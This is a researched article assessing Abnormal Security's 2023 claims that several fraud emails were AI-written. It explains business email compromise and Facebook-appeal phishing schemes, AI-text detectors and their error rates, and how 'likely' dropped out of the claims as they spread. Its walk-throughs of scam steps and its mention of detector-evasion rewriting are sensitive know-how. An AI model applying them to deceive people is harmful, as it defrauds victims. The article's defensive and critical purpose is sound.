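# Abnormal Security's 2023 examples of fraud emails likely written by AI

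## June 2023: the first three emails

On 14 June 2023 Abnormal Security, an American company that sells email protection to businesses, published three fraudulent emails that it had recently stopped for customers, and said that AI had probably written them. One was made to look like a notice from Meta, Facebook's parent company. The senders of the other two posed as an employee who wanted their salary sent to a new bank account and a lawyer with an unpaid invoice. The accompanying post, *Generative AI Enables Threat Actors to Create More (and More Sophisticated) Email Attacks* (2023), by Dan Shiebler, the company's head of machine learning, described the language of the attacks as "strongly suspected to be written by AI". Abnormal published a further set that December.

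He had in mind a type of AI called the large language model (LLM), which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. LLMs had existed for some years, but few people outside the field had used one before ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) released that chatbot to the public as a free research preview on 30 November 2022. The company's president reported a million users within five days, in an account that Willison (2023) reproduced. The obvious attraction for fraudsters was that those with weak English could now get correct English for free. As Shiebler noted, employers had long taught their staff to look for typos and bad grammar in suspicious emails.

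The payroll and attorney emails are examples of business email compromise (BEC), in which an attacker impersonates a trusted person by email, or hijacks that person's account, to ask for money or data. When the impersonated or hijacked party is a supplier, the industry calls it vendor email compromise (VEC), and the attacker usually wants the victim to pay an invoice into the wrong account. The Meta notice is an example of credential phishing, in which an email lures the recipient to a fake page to steal a password. Software can inspect the link that a phishing email needs, but a BEC email is often just a few polite sentences. *What to Do After Receiving a Business Email Compromise Attack* (Baron, 2023), an explainer also from Abnormal, counts a conversational tone and few links or attachments among the hallmarks of BEC, because they help the message get past older filters.

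BEC was already a very large criminal business before ChatGPT was released. Five days before Shiebler's post, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) issued a public warning, *Business Email Compromise*, which reported 277,918 incidents and $50.9 billion in exposed losses (from both attempted and successful thefts) between October 2013 and December 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that period. In 2025, BEC cost victims about $3 billion by IC3's count, second only to investment fraud.

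Abnormal sells protection against emails like these. Its software learns how each user and organization normally behaves, then blocks email that departs from that pattern. The company started in 2018 as Abnormal AI, became Abnormal Security because it thought the market was not ready for a security product built on AI, and returned to its original name in April 2025. Abnormal AI (2025) claimed more than 3,200 customer organizations at the time, and the company's home page, *Behavioral AI Email Security Platform*, gives a later figure of over 4,500. Shiebler ended his post by recommending "modern solutions like Abnormal", and Baron ended hers by recommending behavioural AI of the same type. None of this is a reason to doubt that the three emails existed, since a company that sees so much hostile mail has little need to invent any. But Abnormal gains when readers conclude that their own judgement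 can no longer protect them, so that conclusion needs stronger evidence than the claim that the emails existed.

### The notice from "Meta for Business"

Abnormal Security's *CISO Guide to Generative AI Attacks* (2023), a marketing document for chief information security officers from the same month, includes the text of the Facebook email and also shows how ChatGPT could write a fake vendor's message. The Facebook email was sent on 3 May 2023 to the administrator of a company's Facebook Page. The sender, "Meta for Business", expressed regret that the Page had broken the rules on "hate speech, harassment, or other prohibited content", said it was offline until further notice, and offered an appeal through a button marked "Confirm". The email ended by thanking the reader for cooperating and was signed "The Facebook Team".

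The button led to a phishing page. Anyone who entered their login details there would have given the attackers access to their Facebook profile and, through it, the company's Page. Abnormal did not describe the fake page further, but researchers at Trustwave, a security company that is now part of LevelBlue, had investigated a very similar lure the year before. LevelBlue's *Interactive Phishing Mark II* describes how the victim clicks "Appeal Now" and reaches a chatbot in Facebook Messenger that poses as the support team. The chatbot sends the victim to a fake "Support Inbox", which asks for a name, an email address or mobile number, and the name of the Page. A pop-up window then asks for the password. The next form asks for a six-digit one-time code and shows a countdown, although the site could not send codes and accepted any number the victim typed. Finally, the site sends the victim to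 a genuine Facebook help article, which leaves them little reason to suspect anything.

National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #336* (2022) covered Trustwave's finding on 7 July 2022, nearly five months before ChatGPT came out. The scheme was already complete by then. The email claimed a breach of community standards, threatened to remove the recipient's Page, and included a button to appeal. The writing errors Trustwave picked out were a wrongly capitalized "Page" and a missing full stop. Malwarebytes' *Beware fake Facebook emails saying “your page has been disabled”* (2023) quoted another version that February, also in serviceable English. So if an LLM did write Abnormal's example, it added a little polish and some length to the scheme.

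Abnormal labeled the email "Perfect Grammar", and the grammar is sound, but the email has other flaws. According to the subject line, the Page is "at risk" of being disabled, while according to the body, it is already offline. The sender promises twice that a team will review the appeal. "Page" is capitalized every time in the body except the last.

The sender's address, which ended in outlook.com, was a much better clue, and one that better prose cannot hide. Outlook.com is a free webmail service open to anyone, and Meta has no reason to send enforcement notices from it. In a warning the same month, IC3 told readers to check that a sender's address matches the supposed sender, especially on a phone, where often only the display name is visible. Malwarebytes listed non-Facebook addresses among the signs of this same scam. Abnormal printed the address without comment, but elsewhere in his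 post Shiebler explained that attackers like such accounts because ordinary businesses also use Gmail and Outlook, so a filter cannot simply block all mail from them.

### The employee with a new bank account

The payroll email contained no link. Someone posing as an employee asked the payroll department to update the direct-deposit information for their wages. Shiebler found the message free of errors and as professional as a payroll specialist would expect. He wrote that nothing in it indicated an attack apart from the impersonated sender name.

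Abnormal blocked the email, so the rest of the scheme has to be illustrated from other cases. Abnormal Security's *Threat Actor Convincingly Impersonates Employee Requesting Direct Deposit Update* (2024) describes one from April 2024. The attacker registered a Gmail account, set the display name to that of a real recruitment coordinator, and asked the HR director how to change direct-deposit details. Once someone in HR or payroll replies, the attacker can supply a new account number, and the employee's next wages go to that account.

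IC3's 2019 notice *Business Email Compromise The $26 Billion Scam* describes the same request. Spoofed emails that appeared to come from employees asked HR or payroll to change the employees' direct deposit details, and the new account generally belonged to a prepaid card. IC3 received 1,053 such complaints between January 2018 and June 2019, with an average reported loss of $7,904. This is small for business email compromise (Baron gives an average of just over $125,600 per incident in 2022), presumably because the thief collects one person's wages and the employee soon notices that they are missing.

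Baron recommends calling the supposed sender on a number already on file and asking whether they sent the email. Good prose does not help the attacker much against this defence, because a payroll clerk who makes the call does not have to judge the email's style.

### The attorney with an unpaid invoice

In the third email, an attacker posed as an attorney and requested payment of an outstanding invoice. The law firm was real, which Shiebler saw as an advantage to the fraudster because a suspicious recipient who looked it up would find it. The tone was right for a lawyer, and Shiebler again found no grammatical errors.

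Shiebler presented this email as vendor email compromise (VEC), which he said is dangerous because companies already trust their suppliers. The example fits that explanation only loosely. In Abnormal Security's *CISO Guide to Vendor Email Compromise* (2023), the attacker sends the false invoice from the supplier's own hijacked account, and can often include the amount the customer was expecting because the attacker has read the supplier's mail. Shiebler described only an impersonation. He did not indicate that the attacker had broken into the law firm's email or that the target had ever been its client, so there may have been no existing trust to exploit. The email still counts as VEC in the broad sense, which includes posing as a supplier.

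It looks more like a type of fraud that Abnormal had described seven months earlier. Its *Crimson Kingsnake* (2022) describes a criminal group that impersonated real attorneys at real firms and wrote to companies about overdue payments. Abnormal called the method blind impersonation, because the group knew nothing about the target's dealings and relied on the recipient not looking closely. Between March and November 2022, Abnormal linked the group to 92 web domains that resembled those of 19 law firms and debt collectors.

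Abnormal's staff had also corresponded with the group and reported what happens after an employee replies. The supposed attorney sends a PDF invoice with the firm's logo, a bill number, the firm's real VAT number and the fraudster's bank details. If the employee questions it, a second email may arrive under the name of an executive at the employee's own company, mentioning work from months earlier and authorizing the payment. The display name includes the executive's real email address in parentheses, to distract from the false address that sent the email.

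That account came out on 3 November 2022, twenty-seven days before ChatGPT. The date does not strictly rule out the use of an LLM. In E-Commerce Times' *Gen AI Fueling Surge of Sophisticated Email Attacks*, Shiebler told TechNewsWorld that the 2020 release of OpenAI's GPT-3 had already enabled attackers to use AI. But Abnormal did not suggest that Crimson Kingsnake had used it, and IC3's payroll complaints are older than GPT-3. All three frauds had worked well enough with text written by people.

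### What Shiebler documented and what he asserted

The post is solid evidence that three attacks took place, that their English was clean, and that a detector measuring how predictable each word is to an LLM gave results pointing towards AI for all three. Shiebler also acknowledged, creditably for a vendor's blog, that the method "is not perfect" and can give wrong results on templates and familiar passages.

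His wording elsewhere is less careful. In the introduction he writes that the attacks are "strongly suspected" to be AI-written, but in the headings above the examples he calls them "AI-Generated" and "AI-Created". In the CISO guide, Abnormal drops the qualification and writes of "attacks created by generative AI tools". It also tells readers that the Facebook email would attract more clicks than one that AI had not generated. The post's current web page also has a "Key Insights" box that mentions "zero grammatical errors" and "rapid growth". The box does not appear in Abnormal Security's copy of the post from January 2025, so the company seems to have added it later, and it is weak evidence of what Shiebler claimed in 2023.

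He claimed in the original text that Abnormal was seeing AI-generated attacks "on a near-daily basis", but gave no count. The phrase is almost no evidence of scale, because a company that scans the mail of many large organizations could find one such attack on most days whether AI wrote a tenth of all fraudulent email or a tiny fraction of it. He told VentureBeat that there was a "definite increase" in the share of attacks with AI indicators, again without figures, and that the company was "still doing full analysis" of the extent.

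The other large claim is that generative AI will make it "nearly impossible" for the average employee to tell a fraudulent email from a real one. One passage of the guide omits the word "nearly". Abnormal reported no test of this with employees, though others later ran experiments on whether people fall for such emails more often. The claim is hard to reconcile with the Facebook notice, at least, given its Outlook address.

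The three examples are hard to interpret because Shiebler did not say how many emails the company had run through its detector or what share it flagged. They could have come from a few dozen suspicious messages or from several million. He also did not explain how he chose them. They were probably not typical, because Abnormal states in the guide that most of the AI attacks it had found were credential phishing, while two of the three in the post are BEC.

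He also offered no direct evidence of the tools the attackers used, such as a stray piece of a chatbot's reply left in a message, an AI company's record of the account that produced the text, or a confession. The case for AI authorship therefore rested on the wording of the emails and the detector's analysis of it.

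## How the detector worked and what it could show

An LLM writes by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the text so far, and picking one. It usually picks one of the most probable words, because text built from unlikely words soon stops making sense. People often use words that a model would rank low, because they have particular things to say. So if a model ranks almost every word of a text as highly probable, that is some evidence that an LLM wrote it.

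Shiebler explained that Abnormal's detector used several open-source LLMs to measure how likely each word in an email was, given the words before it. If the words were more consistently likely than in human writing, Abnormal classified the email as possibly written by AI. Shiebler did not name the models or say how consistently likely the words had to be.

### The word-rank test

Abnormal showed its results as coloured text, in the same colour scheme as an older tool, the Giant Language Model Test Room (GLTR). *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) coloured a word green if it was among a language model's top 10 predictions, yellow if it was in the rest of the top 100, red if in the rest of the top 1,000, and purple if it ranked lower.

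The example sentence "Please pay the plumber's invoice by Candlemas" and the ranks below are invented. The test starts with the second word because the first has no words before it.

| Text to the left | Actual next word | Rank | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please | pay | 45 | Yellow |
| Please pay | the | 1 | Green |
| Please pay the | plumber's | 700 | Red |
| Please pay the plumber's | invoice | 6 | Green |
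| Please pay the plumber's invoice | by | 4 | Green |
| Please pay the plumber's invoice by | Candlemas | 15,000 | Purple |

The red and purple would probably disappear if the sentence were "Please pay the attached invoice by Friday", but many people in accounts departments have written that sentence without an LLM.

Human writing also contains a lot of green and yellow. Gehrmann and colleagues found that when GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, ranked the words, human texts used words outside the top 100 only 2.41 times as often as generated texts. At that ratio, if 5% of the words in a generated text fell outside the top 100, about 12% would in a human text, and the other 88% would still be green or yellow. When Google's BERT ranked the words, the ratio was 1.67.

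A difference of this size is useful over a whole article. Gehrmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the share of words in each colour in 300 articles, half of them written by people. Given one generated and one human article, such a classifier would pick out the generated one about 87% of the time. A 90-word email has far fewer words to count, so a few unusual words, or their absence, can change the result.

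The researchers also tried the tool with 35 students in a university class on language processing. The students judged 54.2% of texts correctly without the colours, little better than guessing, and 72.3% with them.

Abnormal's models also lacked the prompt that an attacker would have given a chatbot. If someone asks ChatGPT for an email about a plumber, the request makes "plumber" a likely word for ChatGPT, but a detector without the request may still rate the word as unlikely. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledged that a hidden prompt could be a limitation. It would mostly cause the test to miss AI-written emails, whereas the doubts about Abnormal's examples are mostly about human-written emails being mistaken for AI-written ones.

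### GPTZero and the "OpenAI Detector"

When the word-rank test pointed to AI, Abnormal checked the email with two outside tools, GPTZero and one that Shiebler called "OpenAI Detector". A student, Edward Tian, built GPTZero and put it online on 2 January 2023. According to KQED's *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote an essay*, the tool measured "perplexity" and "burstiness".

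Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N words, it is

exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word | the words before it) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Low perplexity suggests AI. Burstiness is about how much the style varies through a passage, since LLMs tend to keep it even.

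GPTZero was not a very independent check. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) describes GPTZero's perplexity score as the output of a modified GPT-2, which makes that part of the tool very similar to the word-rank test. Both would tend to flag an email made of stock phrases as AI-written.

The name "OpenAI Detector" is ambiguous because OpenAI had released two detectors by then. The first came out in 2019 with the largest version of GPT-2. Microsoft's *roberta-base-openai-detector*, an entry in the company's catalogue of AI models, describes this detector as a model that OpenAI trained on GPT-2's output to recognize such output. The second, launched on 31 January 2023, was a classifier for text from a range of newer systems.

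Shiebler probably meant the older tool, the GPT-2 detector, because its name fits better and at least two of the three June emails were too short for the newer classifier. The newer classifier required at least 1,000 characters, while the GPT-2 detector required only 50 tokens (words or word fragments), according to *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* (Weber-Wulff et al., 2023). Abnormal Security's *The State of Email Security in an AI-Powered World* (2023) reprints all three emails; the payroll email has about 580 characters and the attorney's about 730. The identification remains uncertain because people used such names loosely and Shiebler published no scores from either outside tool.

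Either way, the check was weak. The older detector predated ChatGPT by three years. OpenAI said the newer one was significantly more reliable on text from recent AI systems, but it was still poor. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that the classifier caught 26% of AI-written texts in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI called it "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters and warned that it could not reliably judge very predictable text. The company withdrew it for low accuracy on 20 July 2023, five weeks after Shiebler's post.

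Abnormal named its own system CheckGPT on 8 August 2023 (an unrelated academic detector has the same name). According to Abnormal Security's *Abnormal Announces New Capability to Detect AI-Generated Email Attacks* (2023), CheckGPT started with the same word-likelihood test, then combined the result with an "ensemble of AI detectors" to reach a verdict. The announcement did not identify those detectors or give any error rates. In its report that year, Abnormal Security called CheckGPT's determinations "high-confidence" but conceded that nobody can be certain whether a human or an AI wrote a given attack.

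Outsiders cannot properly repeat the test on the copies in that report, because those contain misspellings such as "infomation", "assitance" and "speesh". LLMs usually assign misspelled words a very low probability, so the errors would make the emails look more human than the originals. Abnormal probably introduced the misspellings by retyping the emails, since its CISO guide prints the Facebook notice without them and the report describes the payroll email as free of typos.

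### Why a human-written scam can look like AI

Shiebler admitted two exceptions, familiar passages and templates, and both are easy for an LLM to predict. LLMs can predict the Bible or the Constitution easily because they processed many copies of the text in training.

Shiebler associated templates with marketing and sales emails, but in the same week as the post, he told VentureBeat that BEC attackers often use them too. He expected generative AI to replace this recurring content with more varied messages. An obvious check would be to see whether the same wording had appeared in earlier attacks, but he did not report doing this for the three emails.

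The payroll email reads like a template. It begins by hoping the message finds the recipient well and closes with thanks for their "time and attention to this matter". In between, the sender asks for help with a direct deposit and offers any documents required, but doesn't mention a bank, a date or any other personal detail, so there are few places where a surprising word could appear. The Facebook notice has the same problem because genuine policy notices are templates. The better a fraudster imitates one, the greener the detector's result, whether or not an LLM helped.

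The attorney email gives more details, including the name of a law firm and a due date. The sender also awkwardly addresses an "Account Officer" and signs off with both "Sincerely" and "Thank you", which suggests that a person at least edited the text.

An example from GLTR's developers shows how templates affect the test. In a web introduction to the tool, Strobelt and Gehrmann analysed an article from the *Washington Post*'s automated reporting system. Almost everything except the names of players and teams came out green or yellow. They treated this as a success, since software had produced the article. But that system, Heliograf, filled in templates and did not need an LLM, so the colours reflected formulaic writing.

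Detectors can also wrongly flag writing by people with limited English. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of them as AI-generated, compared with about 5% of essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. This is probably because people with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false flags fell to 12%.

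This is a problem for Abnormal's argument, which assumes that many attackers write poor English and that ChatGPT has fixed it for them. A non-native fraudster who sticks to simple, safe phrases may also write text that a detector flags. The 61% figure does not apply directly to fraud emails, because TOEFL essays are a different kind of writing and their writers had not copied polished phrases from elsewhere. But many of the people who send such emails are probably non-native English writers, the group whose work detectors most often mislabeled in this experiment.

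Finally, "written by AI" can mean that a chatbot invented the whole email or that it improved the grammar of a fraudster's draft. The word-rank test handles the second case badly. *Is ChatGPT Involved in Texts?* (2023) compares GLTR's colours on sample texts and finds that human writing differs clearly from text ChatGPT wrote in full, but little from text ChatGPT only polished. Abnormal's test could therefore miss emails from fraudsters who already have a working scam and use a chatbot only to tidy up the English, which may be the most natural use for them.

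### Better detectors by 2025

Some detectors have since become much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by each of four LLMs. They chose the cut-off score that suited each detector best.

Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words, were the passages closest in length to the payroll email. On these, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of the human reviews and missed between 0.5% and 5% of the AI-written ones, depending on the LLM. Pangram, a newer commercial detector, wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human reviews and missed no more than 0.5% of the AI-written ones.

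Below 50 words, GPTZero still wrongly flagged at most 3% of human passages in any genre, but it missed up to 44% of AI-written ones. The 44% comes from very few news snippets, probably nine judging by the percentages, so it is weak evidence on its own. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human passages at this length.

The fourth detector was OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, which Abnormal probably used. It wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre, and between 29% and 49% of those under 50 words. Some of its errors on AI-written text must be due to the newer LLMs in this test. Even so, a tool that wrongly flags this much human writing could not have added much to Abnormal's case.

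These results are good evidence that AI detection can work, though it was reasonable in 2023 to think it did not. They do not show how well it works on fraudulent email, because Jabarian and Imas used news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. Of these, only the résumés are particularly formulaic, and they averaged nearly 800 words. Attackers can also disguise their text. After the researchers ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to evade detectors, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them, while Pangram missed at most 5%.

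### How often would a flag be right?

A detector's error rates do not directly give the chance that a flagged email is AI-written. That also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of all the examined emails that an LLM really wrote. If b is the base rate, t is the share of AI-written emails that the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate (the share of human emails that it wrongly flags), then the share of flags that are correct is

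b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 attacks, 5% of them written by LLMs, there would be 50 AI-written emails and 950 human ones. A detector with the rates OpenAI published for its 2023 classifier would correctly flag 13 of the AI-written emails and wrongly flag about 86 of the human ones, so only 13% of its flags would be right.

A second detector may help, but not if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first. If both have OpenAI's rates and their errors are independent, they jointly flag about 3.4 AI-written emails and 7.7 human-written ones, so 31% of the joint flags are correct.

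| Hypothetical check on 1,000 attacks, 50 of them AI-written | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector with OpenAI's 2023 rates | 13 | 85.5 | 13% |
| Two such detectors, independent errors | 3.4 | 7.7 | 31% |
| Two such detectors, identical errors | 13 | 85.5 | 13% |
| GPTZero at its 2025 rates for Amazon reviews | about 48 | about 23 | about 68% |
| Pangram at its 2025 rates for Amazon reviews | about 50 | about 5 | about 91% |

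The experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that detectors share many of their mistakes. If the seven detectors had erred independently, with an average false positive rate of 61%, all seven would have wrongly flagged at most about three of the 91 essays. In fact, all seven flagged the same 18. The mistakes of Abnormal's tools probably also overlapped, because the word-rank test and GPTZero both treat predictable words as a sign of AI writing.

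None of these percentages is an estimate for Abnormal's own emails. The company published no error rates, and nobody knew in June 2023 what share of attacks LLMs had written. If the share was half, even OpenAI's poor classifier would have been right about roughly 74% of the emails it flagged as AI-written. A reader who saw only the coloured emails could not tell which of these situations applied.

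The choice of examples adds another difficulty, because a company with a large pool of flagged emails will naturally publish ones with impressive charts. Shiebler described the three emails as a small percentage of the AI-generated attacks that Abnormal was finding. Selecting for such charts could make the published emails more likely to be AI-written, if nearly solid green is much more common in AI-written emails than in human ones. It could also favour the most formulaic human emails. If only one in 1,000 human-written attacks came out almost entirely green, a million human-written attacks would still supply 1,000 false examples.

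Abnormal's customers did not need the detector to be right about authorship. Shiebler admitted that the method was imperfect and described its result as one of thousands of signals that the company used to decide whether an email was malicious. He also told VentureBeat that signs of AI are not enough to justify blocking an email, since employees use AI for legitimate messages. By August, Abnormal was describing CheckGPT as a step after the initial processing, used to learn more about emails that the platform had already classed as attacks. A false flag at that stage would do far less harm than one that leads a teacher to accuse an innocent student of cheating, because the email would still be a fraud and Abnormal would still block it.

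This is a good defence of the product, but it gives little support to the claim that AI wrote the emails. Most of the other signals, such as an unfamiliar sender or a strange login, help to show that an email is an attack but give almost no evidence of whether the attacker used ChatGPT, an old template or their own words.

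## August to December 2023: a second set of emails and the spread of the claim

In a blog post of 19 December 2023, *Uncovering AI-Generated Email Attacks*, Abnormal Security's chief information security officer, Mike Britton, describes three more attacks that AI had probably written. The post also advertises a longer report, *AI Unleashed*, which has five examples. Readers must fill in a sign-up form to see the two that are not in the post. Members of ISC2, a professional body for security staff, can count the report towards their training.

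Britton drew what he called "a startling conclusion", that attackers "have clearly embraced the malicious use of AI". He also conceded that complete certainty about whether AI created an attack is "nearly impossible". Both statements can be true, because even if each email is uncertain, it can be very likely that AI wrote at least one of them. If each of five emails independently had a 70% chance of being AI-written, the chance that people wrote all five would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But these chances are not independent, because if Abnormal's test misclassifies polished templates as AI writing, it could be wrong about all five.

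### The insurer, Netflix and LYCON

The first email came from "Customer Benefits Insurance Group". It described its attachment as benefits information and an enrolment form, and warned that the recipient could lose coverage if they did not complete and return the form. Abnormal judged that the attachment probably contained malware. Any reply would have gone to a Gmail account.

The second email said that the recipient's Netflix subscription was expiring and linked to a malicious site to renew it. The attacker sent it from a help-desk address on Zendesk, a customer-support platform, that seemed to belong to Teeela, an online toy-shopping app. Britton did not explain how the attacker got access to the address, but he thought it would make the email more convincing. It might help the email pass a filter that accepts mail from Zendesk, but a subscriber who looked closely would have reason to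 doubt a Netflix notice sent from a toy shop's address.

In the third email, someone posing as a business development manager at LYCON, an Australian cosmetics company, wrote that a mid-year audit had found irregularities in the recipient's balance sheet. The sender claimed that LYCON had lost access to its account statements in a crash during a system upgrade, and asked for all open or overdue invoices. The email also told the recipient to stop paying into the old accounts and wait for new bank details after the audit. An impersonator who knew nothing about the recipient's dealings with LYCON could have learned from the reply how much was due.

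Britton showed each email colour-coded by GLTR and concluded that AI had probably written it because most of the words were green. But most words in human writing are also green or yellow, and he gave neither a percentage nor a human-written attack for comparison. Benefits forms and subscription notices also tend to follow templates, whoever sends them.

Britton admitted that the LYCON email had more red in it than the others and attributed this to its formal language. That explanation is weak, because formal business English is full of set phrases that a language model predicts easily, and researchers later found that LLM-written attack emails tend to be more formal than human ones. The red may well come from the story about the audit and the crash, since a model is unlikely to predict such details. A fraudster could have typed them into a chatbot's prompt or straight into the email. A more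 serious problem is that Britton counted green as evidence of AI but explained the red away. If results are read this way, hardly any would count against AI authorship.

The test also highlighted a phone number in the Netflix email, which Britton thought the attacker had forgotten to replace with a legitimate one. Language models can rarely predict the digits of any phone number, so the highlighting doesn't indicate whether AI wrote the text. The number could be a placeholder from a chatbot's draft, but it could just as well come from an old template that the attacker hadn't fully updated.

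Abnormal used the LYCON email again in *5 Emerging Email Attacks to Watch For in 2024* (2023), still describing it as "likely" written by AI. It explained that it had caught the attack because the display name did not match the email address, the sender was unusual, and the text contained financial language. These clues don't depend on whether AI wrote the email, and CheckGPT analysed it only after the attack was caught.

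### The 55% and the 80%

Neither set of emails shows how common AI-written attacks were, and Shiebler gave no figure for the "definite increase" he mentioned to VentureBeat in June. *AI vs AI* (Greenberg, 2023) includes the same statement and his warning that machine translations can also look AI-generated. A fraudster with poor English could have used an online translator years before ChatGPT, and Abnormal's test might flag the result as AI-written.

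In its August press release for CheckGPT, Abnormal Security reported a 55% increase in BEC attacks over the previous six months, and in the same sentence mentioned the "potential for volumes to increase exponentially" as more people adopted generative AI. The company offered no evidence that AI had caused the 55% increase, though a hurried reader could easily conclude that it had.

The figure came from a half-yearly threat report. Abnormal Security's announcement of the report, *Average Organization Integrates 379 Third-Party Applications Into Email Environment* (2023), described the rise as part of a five-year trend. Hill (2023), in *BEC and VEC Attacks on the Rise in 2023*, gave the underlying rates as 1.6 attacks per 1,000 mailboxes in the second half of 2022 and 2.5 in the first half of 2023.

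BEC had been growing quickly before that. In February, Abnormal Security (2023) reported growth of 175% over two years, and ChatGPT was public for only the last month of that period. This averages about 29% every six months, so the 55% rise was faster, and ChatGPT may have contributed to it. But growth had already been speeding up, with an increase of more than 81% over the last two half-years alone.

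Abnormal also surveyed 300 people who worked in security, and Vumetric's *Security leaders have good reasons to fear AI-generated attacks* (2023) covered the results on 25 October. According to the summary, 80% "have confirmed" that their organizations had received AI-generated email attacks "or strongly suspect" it. The full results separate these answers:

| Answer about AI-generated email attacks | Share |
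|---|---|
| Confirmed a substantial presence | 10.5% |
| Confirmed a modest presence | 36.2% |
| Strongly suspected them but had not confirmed them | 33.6% |
| Doubted that they were present | 18.4% |
| Had no idea | 1.3% |

Fewer than half of respondents claimed to have confirmed any AI-written attacks, and it is unclear how they could have done so. Abnormal Security itself wrote that most respondents were making "only educated guesses", because few email security products could tell AI-written attacks from human ones. Yet 86% of respondents believed their own product had at least some ability to do this, which Abnormal attributed partly to overconfidence.

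The company was less consistent about what had caused the growth in attacks. In the summary, it wrote that generative AI was "likely behind the increases" in volume and sophistication. A few pages later, it wrote that "an assumption can be made" that AI was at least partly responsible.

### How "likely" disappeared

Abnormal itself sometimes left out the word "likely". The download page for the December report includes it in the title, "5 Real-World Email Attacks Likely Generated by AI". The page for Abnormal Security's *AI Unleashed* on the company's research site omits it from the title and description but includes it in the text below. Abnormal Security's *Generative AI*, a list of the company's research on the subject, also omits it from the title.

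The "Key Insights" box that Abnormal later added to the June post also makes Shiebler's claims stronger. Shiebler had written that the company classified certain emails as "possibly written by AI". In the box, Abnormal says it "detects AI-written emails". Shiebler had also predicted that AI "will make it nearly impossible" for the average employee to spot an attack, and the box presents this as having already happened.

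Some journalists also left out the uncertainty, though they had less reason than Abnormal to exaggerate. In June, SiliconANGLE's *New report details how cybercriminals are leveraging AI in email attacks* (2023) referred to "these AI-generated emails" and called the test "a reliable indicator of possible AI involvement", whereas Shiebler had claimed only "some indication". In December, SiliconANGLE's *New report warns of a rise in AI-generated email fraud* (2023) again left out "likely". No figures supported the rise in its headline, since Britton had given examples but no count. BetaNews' *How AI is weaponized for cyberattacks* (2023) also opened by treating AI use as a fact, but then quoted Britton's phrase "likely AI-generated".

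KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, made the strongest claim. Its *Analysis of Phishing Emails Shows High Likelihood They Were Written By AI* cited the December report as showing that "the likelihood of emails today being written by AI is very high". Five emails that Abnormal had picked out because they looked AI-written cannot show this about emails in general, or even about fraudulent ones. KnowBe4 also called the green colouring "pretty damning", arguing that a human was unlikely to be so predictable, but humans often are that predictable in templates and routine business writing.

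In KnowBe4's quotation from the report, Abnormal estimates the probability of AI authorship "by utilizing ChatGPT", a "newly-launched tool". The intended word was surely CheckGPT, since ChatGPT was a year old by then and Abnormal's August press release describes CheckGPT in nearly identical terms. It is unclear whether Abnormal or KnowBe4 made the error. Either way, it would lead readers to think that Abnormal had used ChatGPT to judge the emails.

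Abnormal and KnowBe4 also drew different commercial lessons from the same emails. Britton wrote that "only AI can stop AI", and in its survey report, Abnormal called extra staff training "somewhat of an odd decision" for this threat. KnowBe4 concluded that staff needed training to stay vigilant.

The emails seem to have had little influence outside the industry and its press. No government report or academic paper appears to have cited them as evidence.

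### Darktrace's 135% and SlashNext's 1,265%

Two other security companies published much larger increases in 2023. Heinemeyer (2023), in *Cyber Security Threats*, reported that Darktrace had seen "novel social engineering attacks" on its email customers rise by 135% from January to February, "corresponding with the widespread adoption of ChatGPT". Darktrace counted an email as novel if its language differed strongly from that of other phishing emails. It did not test whether AI had written any of the novel emails.

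ChatGPT was already public in both months, so the figure does not compare the periods before and after its release. Heinemeyer also said that the total number of email attacks on Darktrace's customers had stayed steady since the release, but that fewer relied on malicious links and their text had become longer and more complex.

Darktrace counted emails with unusual language, while Abnormal flagged emails with predictable language. One email can be both, because an LLM can easily predict fluent business prose, which may have been rare among phishing emails. Still, it is odd that such different measurements were both taken as signs of ChatGPT when neither company had published a test on emails of known authorship.

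Some coverage soon attributed the rise Darktrace had reported to generative AI. Rappler, a Philippine news site, was more careful, describing the company as "juxtaposing" the rise with the adoption of AI. ITPro's *Novel social engineering attacks soar 135% amid uptake of generative AI* said the increase "matches the adoption rate of ChatGPT", and Sjouwerman (2023), in *Social Engineering Attacks Utilizing Generative AI Increase by 135%*, wrote on KnowBe4's blog that the attacks came "from Generative AI". The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, has an entry titled *Novel social engineering attacks surge by 135 percent driven by generative AI*. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and a notice warns that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

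SlashNext (2023) announced on 30 October that malicious phishing messages had risen 1,265% since the last quarter of 2022. Its chief executive, Patrick Harr, acknowledged "some debate" about AI's influence on crime, but said that the timing of the rise "is not a coincidence". Security Boulevard's *SlashNext* (2023) directly attributed the rise to ChatGPT in its headline, "ChatGPT Led to a 1,265% Jump in Phishing Attacks".

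SlashNext reported an average of 31,000 phishing attacks a day. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext’s 2023 report on phishing* (2023) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many messages it examined to find them. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much of the increase came from more phishing and how much from SlashNext scanning more messages or detecting attacks better.

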